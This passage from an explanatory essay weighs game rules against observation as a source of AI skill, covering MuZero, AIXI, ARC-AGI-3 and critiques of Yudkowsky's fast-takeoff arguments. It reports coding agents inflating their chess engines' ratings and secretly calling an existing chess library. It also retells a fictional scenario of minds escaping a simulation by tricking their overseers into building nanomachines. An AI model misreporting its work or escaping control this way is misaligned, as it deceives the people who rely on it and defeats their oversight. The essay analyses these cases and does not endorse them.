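| Spanner (collect tools along a one-way corridor) | 30 | 73 | 70 |
| Transport | 54 | 28 | 59 |
| Sokoban | 43 | 38 | 30 |
| Floortile | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| All eight puzzles (720 tasks) | 324 | 371 | 373 |

The written heuristics did this even though they ran in a slow Python planner built for teaching, while the others ran in optimised C++. With the standard FF heuristic, the Python planner solved only 243 tasks. DeepSeek R1's 200 heuristics cost about six dollars in total. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, a 2025 paper on a broader kind of planning that includes numbers, also reports matching the best planners in many cases.

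The advantage is uneven. Blocksworld and Spanner both have simple strategies that solve any task quickly, although DeepSeek's heuristics do not encode them explicitly. The standard heuristics did better in Sokoban, which has no known simple strategy. Blocksworld is also a textbook example in AI, so the model's training data very probably included it.

### Writing the whole engine

The next step is to have the model write the search program too. *AutoHarness*, a 2026 paper, went furthest for one-player games. Google's fairly small Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote complete Python players for 16 text games in up to 256 rounds of revision, and these players needed no language model during play. They did better than GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting in three games, worse in five and equally well in eight. Running them cost almost nothing, while testing GPT-5.2 cost about $640. The researchers expected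 two-player games to be much harder, because a player usually has to search during the game to deal with the opponent's replies.

In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, a DeepMind team used a language model to develop a search program for such games. The model repeatedly proposed changes to the program, and an automatic system played games with each version to decide which to develop further. The same process produced a separate heuristic for each of 50 training games. The team then compared the search program with rivals on games not used in its development, giving them all the same heuristics. It ranked above AlphaZero's selection formula in 62 per cent of 19 existing games and 70 per cent of 360 newly generated ones. When the heuristics came from trained neural networks instead, the two methods performed about equally well.

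The team also played its programs against specialised engines in ten board and card games. At medium and high settings, the engines won nearly every game. At the lowest settings, the team's programs scored 32 to 41 per cent in Othello, at most 10 per cent in Go on a 9 × 9 board and at most 7 per cent in chess. In Leduc poker, an ideal opponent could win 0.91 chips per hand from the best version, almost as much as from a player who folds to every bet. Adding the function that guessed the opponent's cards from earlier bets raised that loss to 1.21 chips, because an opponent can exploit such guesses by playing deceptively.

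These programs mainly lacked a good heuristic, and better search could not make up for that. But the heuristics the language model wrote beat the small networks the team had trained by self-play, so a language model may still be the better choice when there is little time for training.

In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex build 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages, without any advice about chess. Both are coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and test software by themselves. The strongest engines were rated about 1,900 to 2,100, roughly the level of a strong club player and far below Stockfish. An engine in a common language usually took a handful of prompts and cost between $2 and $30.

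The agents judged their own progress poorly. They rated their engines by playing too few games at too fast a pace, and the ratings were 200 to 1,100 points too high. The agents also cheated on a few engines by having them call an existing chess library.

Almost all the engines followed the same plan, which human programmers developed over decades: search ahead, skip moves that cannot affect the result, store positions already examined, and score the rest with hand-written rules about pieces and squares. Acher and Jézéquel left chess knowledge out of the prompt and the agents wrote new code, but the design came from what the agents' models had learned in training.

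These engines are weak by chess standards, but a coding agent can now write a specialised program for a new game in a fairly short session. This shortens the time before a general player has specialised programs to compete with.

### Mathematics as a game

Formal mathematics also has complete rules. The axioms are the starting position, the rules of inference are the legal moves, and the statement to prove is the goal. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step, so a proof is easy to check, like a solution to a Rubik's cube. But proofs have no maximum length, so no table could hold every position. The rules also don't determine which theorems are worth proving.

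In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Gabriel Poesia and colleagues describe Minimo, a program that starts with the axioms and no human proofs or text. It makes up mathematical statements, tries to prove them and trains on the results. It aims for statements that are hard for it but still provable, so the problems become more difficult as it improves. The Generals.io program similarly started with easier games, in which the bases were close together. Minimo became better at both posing and proving problems in elementary logic, arithmetic and group theory. It did learn from rules alone, but at the level of textbook exercises.

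The famous results of 2026 came from models that had learned from human writing. In September, OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow, and wrote out the whole result in Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that hours earlier Tristan Buckmaster had described progress on the problem with Levent Alpöge, building on a research programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

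On 20 November, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that independent computer checks also confirmed a later version of 76,000 lines.

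The Lean file shows that the theorem follows from the rules, regardless of who or what found the proof. Finding the proof took much more than the rules. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Claude had also learned from a vast amount of human writing, including plenty of number theory. Even the formal statement took human work, which Loeffler and Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). They added the statement to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, along with the theory of the functions it concerns.

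If each line of the short version contained only ten bits of information, a blind search would have to go through roughly 2⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible proofs. Prior knowledge must have ruled out nearly all of them, whether it came from human mathematics, Claude's earlier attempts or Alpöge's suggestions. In principle, a program like Minimo could build up the same knowledge from the axioms, as AlphaZero did for chess from the rules, but nobody has come close to showing that this would work for a theorem this difficult.

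### Is this still "from the rules alone"?

A language model does not, in the strict sense, work without sensory data, because it has learned from text that records what people have seen, tried and worked out. This text can help with a game because it contains general techniques such as tree search, thousands of programs that use them, and sometimes advice on the game itself, as with chess. It also describes the physical world, although it is hard to see how that would help anyone play Connect Four.

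Still, a language model can count as a general solver, since nobody has to do new work for each game. Its training data is an extreme case of the general knowledge that builders may put in beforehand, provided that the data doesn't include the game. The newly invented games in these studies are therefore better evidence of generality than chess or Blocksworld.

The harder question is how much of the skill comes from the text and how much from computing on the rules. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, provide a useful test case. They trained a language model on exercises that it set for itself. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out one of these three items from the others, and the computer checks the answer. To keep the exercises at a suitable level, the model earns a reward for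 each one it sets:

reward = 1 − (share of attempts that succeed), or 0 if all of them succeed or all fail.

An exercise that the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. This is a kind of self-play in which the Python language serves as the rules.

The paper describes the method as using no external data, which is true of this stage of training, but the method starts from a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text (pretraining). The resulting models scored an average of 1.8 points higher across mathematics and programming than earlier models trained on human-written problems.

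In one comparison, the gain from self-training depended heavily on the model's pretraining. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to two versions of the Qwen model, both with about seven billion weights, one of which had received extra pretraining on code. The code version began 3.6 points behind in mathematics and ended 0.7 points ahead, because it gained 15.2 points and the other gained 10.9. Larger models also gained more, by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for three sizes, but a larger network might learn faster for reasons other than pretraining. These results don't show what the method would do without any pretraining. It would probably not get started, because a network with random weights would almost never write a Python program that runs.

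To separate the two contributions, researchers could train three models of the same design, with the same total amount of computation:

- one from random weights, using only self-play on a large collection of formal games;
- one on text from which they had removed everything about games, puzzles and search methods;
- one on ordinary text.

Each model would then receive the same new games, written in a formal language with scrambled names, and could practise on them for between a minute and a month. The games should be small enough to solve by backward induction, so the researchers could count every mistake.

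The main measurement would be how much computation each model needs to reach a given strength. By Achille and Soatto's theorem that past data increases speed, a model that reaches that strength 1,000 times faster has about ten more bits of relevant information. If the model trained without text eventually catches up, pretraining only saved time. If it levels off at a lower strength, pretraining supplied something that computing on the rules did not replace, at least within a month. The gap between the two models trained on text would show how much of pretraining's benefit came from earlier human work on games.

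A cheaper version would use existing models and give each one the same game twice, once under its usual name and once with scrambled names and a few changed rules. A much weaker solver for the altered game would suggest that the model had relied on its memory of the original. But the test can't remove a model's general knowledge of programming and search, which is probably most of what it uses on a new game.

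## How much harder is it when the rules must be learned from observation?

A program that isn't given a game's rules has to learn how the game works by acting and observing the results. With unlimited practice, this may make little difference. DeepMind's MuZero searched ahead without being given the rules of chess, shogi or Go and became about as strong as AlphaZero, which had them. When practice is limited, the result depends mostly on the program's prior knowledge. One program that started with almost none needed hundreds of thousands of moves to learn tic-tac-toe, while the best language models of 2026 can work out unfamiliar video games in fewer actions than a typical person.

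### Planning with a learned model

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise the end of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three uses with a world model, a program or network that predicts what follows from an action. MuZero's world model has three parts:

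- a function h that turns the recent board positions into a set of numbers, called the hidden state;
- a function g that takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state, along with any points scored;
- a function f that takes a hidden state and gives move probabilities p and an expected result v, as AlphaZero's network does.

The search looks ahead by applying g repeatedly. Beyond the current board, it uses only hidden states and the estimates that f makes from them.

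In training, the program takes a position from one of its past games and feeds the model the next five moves of that game. After each move it compares the model's estimates with what happened. For board games the loss is

l = Σ [(z − vₖ)² − Σ πₖ(a) log pₖ(a)] + c‖θ‖²,

where the first sum runs over k = 0 to 5. This is AlphaZero's loss applied six times, once at the starting position and once after each of the five moves. As before, z is the result of the game and π gives the search's move probabilities.

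MuZero's hidden state only has to contain whatever helps to predict good moves and results. The loss doesn't require it to record where the pieces are, so MuZero doesn't learn the rules in a form that anyone could read, and it may leave out rules that don't affect the result.

With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, even though its network did less computation per position. MuZero also played Go about as well as AlphaZero when both searched for up to ten seconds, about a hundred times longer than in training.

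### What DeepMind still told MuZero

Schrittwieser and colleagues describe this as mastering the games "without any knowledge of the game rules". That is true of the search, but people still supplied some information:

- At the actual position on the board, though not in the search, MuZero received the list of legal moves. Deeper in the search it could consider illegal ones, but the network soon learned not to suggest moves that never occurred in its games.
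- A correct implementation of the rules carried out every move, ended each game and reported the result.
- The researchers encoded boards and moves as grids, much as for AlphaZero. For chess they supplied the last 100 positions instead of eight, so that the network could predict draws correctly. The fifty-move rule covers exactly 100 moves, counting both players, so this choice reflects knowledge of the rules.

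MuZero could also play as many games as its training required. The paper doesn't report a total for the board games, but 1,000 of Google's TPU chips generated them, and the program always trained on the latest million. If MuZero played as many games of chess as AlphaZero, it made about 4.4 billion real moves, while AlphaZero's simulator had to compute about 3.5 trillion. A learned model can therefore greatly reduce the amount of real interaction needed, but billions of moves are practical only when the real game is itself a fast computer program.

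The researchers also trained MuZero on 57 Atari video games, with the screen as its input. Its median score was 2,041 per cent on a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 100. Training took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames per second. A version that reused its past experience more heavily reached 731 per cent with 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. In 2021 a successor passed the average human score with about two hours of play per game.

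In one of the 57 games, *Montezuma's Revenge*, MuZero scored zero, while the human tester scored 4,753. The player has to take a long series of correct actions to earn any points, so a program that starts with random actions may never receive a reward. With a specification, developers can often avoid this problem by starting from easier positions, as in Generals.io, or by working backwards from the goal, as with Rubik's cube.

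### When prediction errors add up

Suppose a planner has learned a rule for what each action does, and the rule is right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step of a 50-step plan goes as predicted is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. Small differences in accuracy matter a lot in long plans:

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps all correct | 50 steps | 200 steps |
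|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 100% (the rules themselves) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

To get a 50-step plan right 99 per cent of the time, the planner could make only about one error in 5,000 steps.

Replanning after each action keeps the planner's errors from accumulating, because each new plan starts from the true position. In the example, the planner would find that its prediction was wrong once per 100 actions on average, and would adjust its plan. This removes the problem if the planner can see the true position, can recover from a wrong prediction, and has a model good enough to pick sensible next actions.

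Recovery isn't always possible. In Sokoban, a box pushed into the wrong corner can't be moved out. With an error rate of 1 per cent per step, if one error in ten is fatal and the others only cause a detour, the planner has a 0.999⁵⁰, or 95 per cent, chance of avoiding a fatal error over 50 steps. If every error is fatal, the chance falls to 60 per cent, the same as without replanning.

Replanning also fails when the model is wrong in the same way every time. In Aguilar Martín's war game, the program that planned with a simulator lacking a scoring rule kept losing because each new search repeated the error.

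When a planner relies on a learned model, comparing more plans can make it more likely to choose one that the model wrongly predicts will win. Suppose it compares 100 losing plans, and the model has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly predicting a win for each. The chance that at least one looks like a win is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and if one does, the planner will choose it. With the true rules, a plan that wins in the search also wins in the game, provided the search has covered every reply.

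In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues added a network to MuZero that turns its hidden states back into pictures, so they could compare the predicted boards and screens with the real ones. In Go on a 9 × 9 board and in Gomoku (five in a row), the predictions stayed fairly close even over a whole game, though the stones became blurred after about 20 moves. In three Atari games, the predictions drifted badly beyond five steps, the number used in training. Small moving objects, such as the ball in *Breakout*, were often blurred or missing.

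MuZero still played well because its search compensated for many of the errors, although very large searches made it weaker. Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that searching beyond about 100 simulations brought no improvement in Atari.

A learned model is probably least reliable for actions the program rarely tries. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) compared searches that used the learned model with searches that used the true one. In the two simplest of its three tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, the learned model fell further behind the true one when MuZero's move probabilities no longer guided the search. MuZero's training games consist mostly of moves it rates highly, so it has little data about the others, whereas a specification is equally accurate for good and bad moves.

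### Learning with almost no assumptions

MuZero's design assumes grids and, for board games, two players who take turns. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, assumes only that some computer program produces its observations and rewards. AIXI considers every such program, discards those that contradict what it has seen, and gives a program q of length l(q) bits the weight 2⁻ˡ⁽q⁾. It then chooses the action a with the largest value of

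Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽q⁾ × V_q(a),

where V_q(a) is the total reward the agent would get by starting with a if q were the true program.

Suppose the agent has pressed a button ten times and a light has come on each time. A 20-bit program predicts that it always will, and a 30-bit program predicts that it will stop after ten presses. The shorter program has 2¹⁰ (1,024) times the weight of the longer one. If these were the only candidates, the agent would assign a probability of 99.9 per cent to the light coming on again.

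Nobody can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an output. Joel Veness, Hutter and others built an approximation, described in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), that considers only models that predict the next bit from at most the last D bits. There are more than 2 to the power 2ᴰ⁻¹ of these models, but a method called context tree weighting averages over all of them with only about D steps of work per bit. The program then plans with Monte Carlo tree search, using the averaged model as its simulator.

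The program was not told the rules, but it learned to play tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, and several small maze and guessing games well. In tic-tac-toe, it received the board as a string of bits and lost points for trying to mark an occupied square. In a simplified Pac-Man with limited vision, it learned to find food and avoid ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts when it could eat them.

Learning tic-tac-toe from observation took about 500,000 moves against a random opponent, or at least 100,000 games. Given the rules, backward induction evaluates fewer than 19,683 board arrangements and finishes almost instantly on an ordinary computer. Learning Kuhn poker took about five million moves, although there are only six ways to deal the cards. These results give some idea of how much having the rules helps a learner with almost no other knowledge. The comparison isn't exact, since a method designed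 for board games would need far fewer observations.

### Recovering the rules in GDL

The Stanford competition gave programs a game's rules and asked them to play. In *Inductive general game playing*, Cropper, Evans and Law (2019) reversed the task by giving a program records of play and asking it to work out the rules. They took 50 games from the competition and divided each into four tasks: learning which moves are legal, what the moves do, how the game is scored and when it ends.

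For rock-paper-scissors, one record shows that the first player chose rock, the second chose paper, and the second player's score went from 0 to 1. The program's input also includes which object beats which and the fact that 1 comes after 0. The program has to find a general rule, such as "your score goes up by one if your choice beats your opponent's". The standard description of the game uses the concepts of winning, losing and drawing a round, which the program has to invent.

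Cropper and colleagues tested four systems for learning logical rules and some simpler methods:

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Tasks solved perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Call every statement true | 48% | 4% |
| Copy the most similar past cases | 80% | 19% |
| Metagol (logical rules) | 69% | 34% |
| ILASP (logical rules) | 86% | 40% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a method's accuracy on true statements and its accuracy on false ones. ILASP did best on both measures. But a general player needs all four parts of a game, so ILASP can't have recovered more than 40 per cent of the games completely. Copying past cases was more accurate than Metagol on average but solved far fewer tasks perfectly, so copying can predict most of what happens in a game without capturing its rules.

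The learning systems struggled partly because the rules were long and relied on concepts the systems weren't given. To learn who wins Connect Four, a program has to discover rows, columns and diagonals, then combine them into the concept of a line. The standard description of the scores contains 72 basic conditions, and it would contain more than 400 without intermediate concepts like "line".

A program that missed the diagonals would still be right about the many positions that contain no diagonal line, but it would lose to an opponent who builds one. Rare rules are especially easy to miss. If a rule matters in one random game in 1,000, a program has to watch about 3,000 games to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. One example may not be enough, because several rules could explain the same event.

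### Working out hidden rules in video games

Language models start with much more knowledge than these systems. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests how well they can use it. A model is given a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of available actions. It has to discover what the squares represent, what the actions do and what the goal is.

The score depends on how many actions the model takes. On each level, the test compares the model's efficiency with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A model scores 100 per cent if it finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline.

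The best score rose from 0.51 per cent at launch to 7.78 per cent in July. The models have improved greatly since then, but scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. Model makers' harnesses also preserve its reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the combined effect of preserving reasoning and compressing long histories on GPT-5.6.

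| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. The best entry in ARC Prize's public contest, where winning programs must run offline, scored 72.56 per cent.

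Several of the successful systems infer the rules as code. Zeng and colleagues built a harness in which a model decides which parts of the screen are objects, then writes a program for how they behave. The system tests the program against everything that has happened so far, plans with it, and revises it when a prediction fails. The harness raised the score on the public games to 99 per cent with two Claude models, without changing their weights. That score is slightly inflated, because the researchers used the stronger model to replay games that had gone badly and kept the better result. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra did something similar on its own, writing the game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of the position.

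This is a clear advance on Aguilar Martín's experiments, in which language models failed to infer a single missing rule from examples. ARC-AGI-3 is easier in one respect, since a model can choose actions that test its guesses. Its designers also made sure people could solve every game without instructions. That condition excludes rules that come up only once in 1,000 games, so the test largely leaves out the rare rules that are hardest to learn from observation.

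The action count also omits the thinking between actions. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000. In the standard harness, the model scored 38.6 per cent for about $48,000 at the medium reasoning setting and 62.7 per cent for about $26,000 at the maximum. The total cost fell because the model needed fewer moves when it reasoned more about each one, so computation replaced some of the observation.

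MuZero needed an enormous number of observations because it began with random weights, while GPT-6 Astra had already learned from human text about objects, keys, doors and the habits of game designers. A fair test of how much a specification helps would hold this prior knowledge constant, for example by giving one model the same games with and without their source code and comparing the actions and computing time it needs. The model could plan the whole game before its first move if it had the code, but without it even a perfect reasoner would have to use some actions to find out which of the possible games it was playing.

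## How much sensory data do fast-takeoff arguments assume?

A superintelligence in the physical world would have no specification of its rules, so anyone who argues for a fast takeoff has to assume something about how much it must observe before it can act effectively. In *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with his commentary in the middle, Yudkowsky suggested that very little observation might be enough.

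### The story and its moral

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to flicker, one star per second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. People read the changes as a string of bits.

The string is very repetitive. Each group of 32 bits closely resembles the next group and also the group 512 places later, so people arrange the groups in a grid 512 columns wide. The flickering stops after a month and a half, with 256 rows complete:

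32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte.

After ten years of study, people have two main theories: the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton. The first 128 bits of a second grid are enough to favour the five-dimensional space, in which some objects have moved slightly. A third grid arrives after another ten years and shows how the motion is changing, so people have to make major revisions to their physics. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as people expect. If all seven grids are the same size, they total less than four megabytes, about as much as one phone photograph.

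The senders are slow-thinking aliens who are running this Earth as a simulation. The humans work out the aliens' psychology, talk them into providing Internet access, and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans. The humans in the story stand for an AI in our world.

Yudkowsky concludes that people, including Einstein, use their sensory data far less efficiently than they could. The claim that has drawn most of the criticism is that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity (Einstein's 1915 theory, in which gravity is the curvature of space and time) by the third frame. He adds that it might even guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass. It might still rank Newton's theory higher, but general relativity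 would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

### The argument step by step

The commentary can be rebuilt as five premises:

1. The basic laws of physics are simple enough for a short program to state them.
2. A mind can develop the mathematics it needs without observing anything. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein needed it.
3. A few frames of video contain enough information to pick out the laws, or at least to put them on a short list.
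4. People use only a tiny part of the information in what they observe.
5. A superintelligence would use far more of it.

If all five hold, a superintelligence would soon have the right laws among its candidates. An argument for a fast takeoff also requires the premise that a mind with the right laws needs few further observations to gain power over the world.

Self-play and machine-found proofs support the second premise. The first also seems reasonable, although "short" is relative. The third and fifth are more doubtful, and testing the third requires a measure of how much can be learned from an observation.

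### What one bit can rule out

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit: one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that each hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next bit, and that the hypotheses predicting a 1 have a combined probability of q. If a 1 appears, the other hypotheses are out, and they had a probability of 1 − q. If a 0 appears, the loss is q. The expected loss is

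q × (1 − q) + (1 − q) × q = 2q(1 − q),

which is largest at q = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. A surprising bit can eliminate much more. If q is 0.01 and a 1 appears, 99 per cent of the probability is gone. But that happens only once in a hundred times, so the expected loss is just 2 per cent.

Twenty bits can single out one of about a million (2²⁰) equally likely hypotheses if each bit halves the possibilities. A learner that rules out only a quarter of the remaining hypotheses with each bit needs 49 bits, and one that rules out 1 per cent needs about 1,400.

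These numbers are small compared with the amount of data in a video. A 640 × 480 webcam frame with 24 bits per pixel contains about 7.4 million bits. If a program for general relativity took up a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, a single frame would contain about 900 times as many bits.

This comparison, the intuitive core of the third premise, is misleading. Yudkowsky himself notes that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. Most of the bits in a picture of an apple concern the apple, the lighting and the camera. A program that predicts the pixels must describe all of these as well as the laws of physics, and describing them could easily take more bits than describing the laws.

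The frames also can't help to choose between two theories that predict the same frames. The rule is

new odds = old odds × P(frames | relativity) / P(frames | Newton).

Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's predictions by less than one part in a billion, which is far too little to see in a webcam picture perhaps a thousand pixels wide. The fraction on the right is therefore almost exactly 1, however long the apple falls. If the program for relativity is 100 bits longer than Newton's, and the superintelligence weights theories as AIXI does, halving the weight for each extra bit, the odds for relativity start at about 1 in 10³⁰ and hardly change.

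This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's sentence, since he allows Newtonian mechanics to rank first. But "under direct consideration" then means only that the superintelligence would have thought of general relativity, without any evidence that favoured it over a simpler theory.

### Little data is different from no data

Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence would need little data, but still some. The people in his story can't settle on a theory until the second grid arrives, and the third proves their physics wrong. They later learn a great deal from the aliens' physics papers, which report experiments. Each bit of data can teach only a limited amount, so without any observations every hypothesis would stay at its starting probability. A program that has the rules of chess doesn't need observations to work out which game it is playing.

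He also doubts that any mind could use its data with nearly full efficiency. He writes that he would bet against it, though not at very extreme odds.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considers whether the need for data could slow a fast takeoff. He writes that only the speed of thought limits progress in mathematics, whereas progress in high-energy physics and astronomy depends on scarce instruments. He infers that most research is closer to mathematics, because most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep, while nobody would let a large telescope or particle accelerator stand idle. He concedes that sensors and robotic hands take much longer to build than software takes to rewrite, so they could become the bottleneck for an AI that improves itself.

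He replies that a modern superintelligence would have a great deal to work with. One dropped into the thirteenth century without any knowledge of physics or chemistry might take a while to build advanced tools. Today it would have vast stores of data, and companies that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours. If it could predict the structures of proteins by thought alone, it might design molecular machines and order the parts by mail.

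Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a whole civilisation in a locked box with a slow Internet connection. In a joking footnote, the AI complains that it took over the world in four days but had to wait 20,000 subjective years for its proteins. This would mean it thinks about two million times faster than a person. His scenario still includes experiments and waiting, but he expects the wait to look short from outside.

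By 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold could predict the structures of many single proteins about as accurately as experiments measure them, so computing can replace a great deal of laboratory work. But AlphaFold had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, and molecular nanotechnology did not follow soon afterwards.

### Many universes fit three frames

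In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the falling-apple claim in detail. titotal took it to mean that a superintelligence would rate Newton's law of gravity as highly probable after three frames, and general relativity as fairly probable after one frame of an apple and one of grass. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, as titotal partly acknowledges, but closer to what a takeoff argument would need, because a theory is of little use to an AI that has no reason to rely on it.

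titotal concedes a good deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the patterns near its centre shift further than those near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can reveal acceleration. After that the returns diminish quickly, because the twenty-first frame of a steady fall contains almost nothing that the first twenty did not.

The main difficulty is that Newton's law concerns the attraction between masses, and the video doesn't show any. Two apples fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. For apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, the force is

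F = Gm²/r² = 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1² / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

In ten seconds, this would move each apple by about 1.3 nanometres, hundreds of times less than the wavelength of visible light. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times more force. titotal's figure for the distance is about ten times smaller, apparently because of an error in converting force to acceleration, but the conclusion is the same.

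Explaining the fall by attraction requires an enormous unseen mass below the picture. More simply, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in the 1790s, but he needed large lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The classic evidence for relativity over Newton's theory is even harder to obtain. It includes a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds per century and a bending of starlight near the Sun by 1.75 arcseconds.

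The spaceship is less of a rival theory than it appears, because Einstein's path to general relativity began with the idea that an observer in a closed room can't distinguish gravity from steady acceleration. Two unequal apples falling at the same rate hint at this idea, so a very good reasoner might get from the apples to one of relativity's central ideas. It would still need a reason to think nothing travels faster than light, which the fall doesn't provide.

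titotal also reveals that both of the pictures in the essay are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A mind that confidently inferred either theory from them would be wrong about the world that produced them. Real footage would contain more clues, particularly in how light behaves, but the example shows that pictures that look perfectly ordinary to us can come from a world with other laws.

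### Sufficient data still takes work to use

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked at Amazon and Google Brain, grants for the sake of argument that three frames contain enough information. But a mind can't feasibly infer everything that follows from its data, just as it can't feasibly work out perfect play from the rules of chess.

The essay's central argument is that inference happens in steps, many of which depend on earlier ones. For example, nobody learns to raise numbers to powers before learning to multiply. A mind can skip steps only if it already has the knowledge to do so. Built-in assumptions count as knowledge too, and they must also come from somewhere. The author concludes that no system can go instantly from knowing nothing to being superintelligent.

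That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. The author admits not knowing how many steps it takes to discover gravity. A commenter pointed out that AlphaZero rediscovered centuries of chess theory within hours, and the author replied that playing millions of games takes a lot of processing. Both are right, because AlphaZero took many steps but ran on fast machines. Yudkowsky calculated in 2013 that an ordinary processor could carry out about 10¹⁴ sequential events in a day, while a neuron fires about 100 times per second, or fewer than 10⁷ times a day. A processor's events are much simpler than thoughts, so the ratio overstates the processor's advantage, but a long chain of steps need not take a long time.

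Another reader questioned how much built-in knowledge is necessary. Human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, and people learn to speak from far less language than AI models receive. The author called this surprising, but replied that the complicated process of turning DNA into a person may contain information of its own. The example suggests that much better use of data is possible. It also supports the author's point that knowledge has a source, because evolution took billions of years to produce that DNA.

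A third group of commenters treated the apple example as an ideal that no real machine has to reach. One suggested that a superintelligence could consider millions of theories at once and choose actions that work under most of them, without ever settling on a theory of gravity. The same commenter thought that three frames would probably be too few for effective action.

### Waiting for the world to answer

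In the 2011 essay where he asked for a self-taught chess program, Kruel also argued that a real mind needs time to learn, because it has to act under uncertainty and wait for its environment to respond. He accepted that a mind with unlimited computing power could in principle acquire its abilities by induction. His example was a computer copy of an adult human mind that has only an Internet connection and wants to become good at seduction. He argued that it would need some kind of body or avatar, and then a lot of reactions from other people.

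How long a learner must wait depends on its choice of experiments. Suppose that there are 2²⁰ equally likely hypotheses and that each experiment gives a reliable yes or no after one week:

| Kind of experiment | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Each splits the hypotheses in half, and all 20 can run at once | 1 week |
| Each splits the hypotheses in half, but its design depends on the previous result | 20 weeks |
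| Each tests a single hypothesis, one after another | about 10,000 years on average |

A more intelligent learner may find experiments that split the possibilities evenly, where a less intelligent one would test them one by one. This can enormously reduce the number of experiments needed, which supports Yudkowsky's view that people learn inefficiently. But faster thinking doesn't shorten an experiment that takes a week, so a mind that thinks millions of times faster than a person would spend nearly all of its time waiting for results.

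Kruel's example looks weaker now than it did in 2011. Language models learned a great deal about conversation from text before they talked to anyone, because the text records how people reacted to one another. The machine didn't have to collect this feedback itself, although someone did. His argument still applies where no record exists, as with the effect of a new drug or a particular person's response to an unusual offer.

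### Facts that the laws leave open

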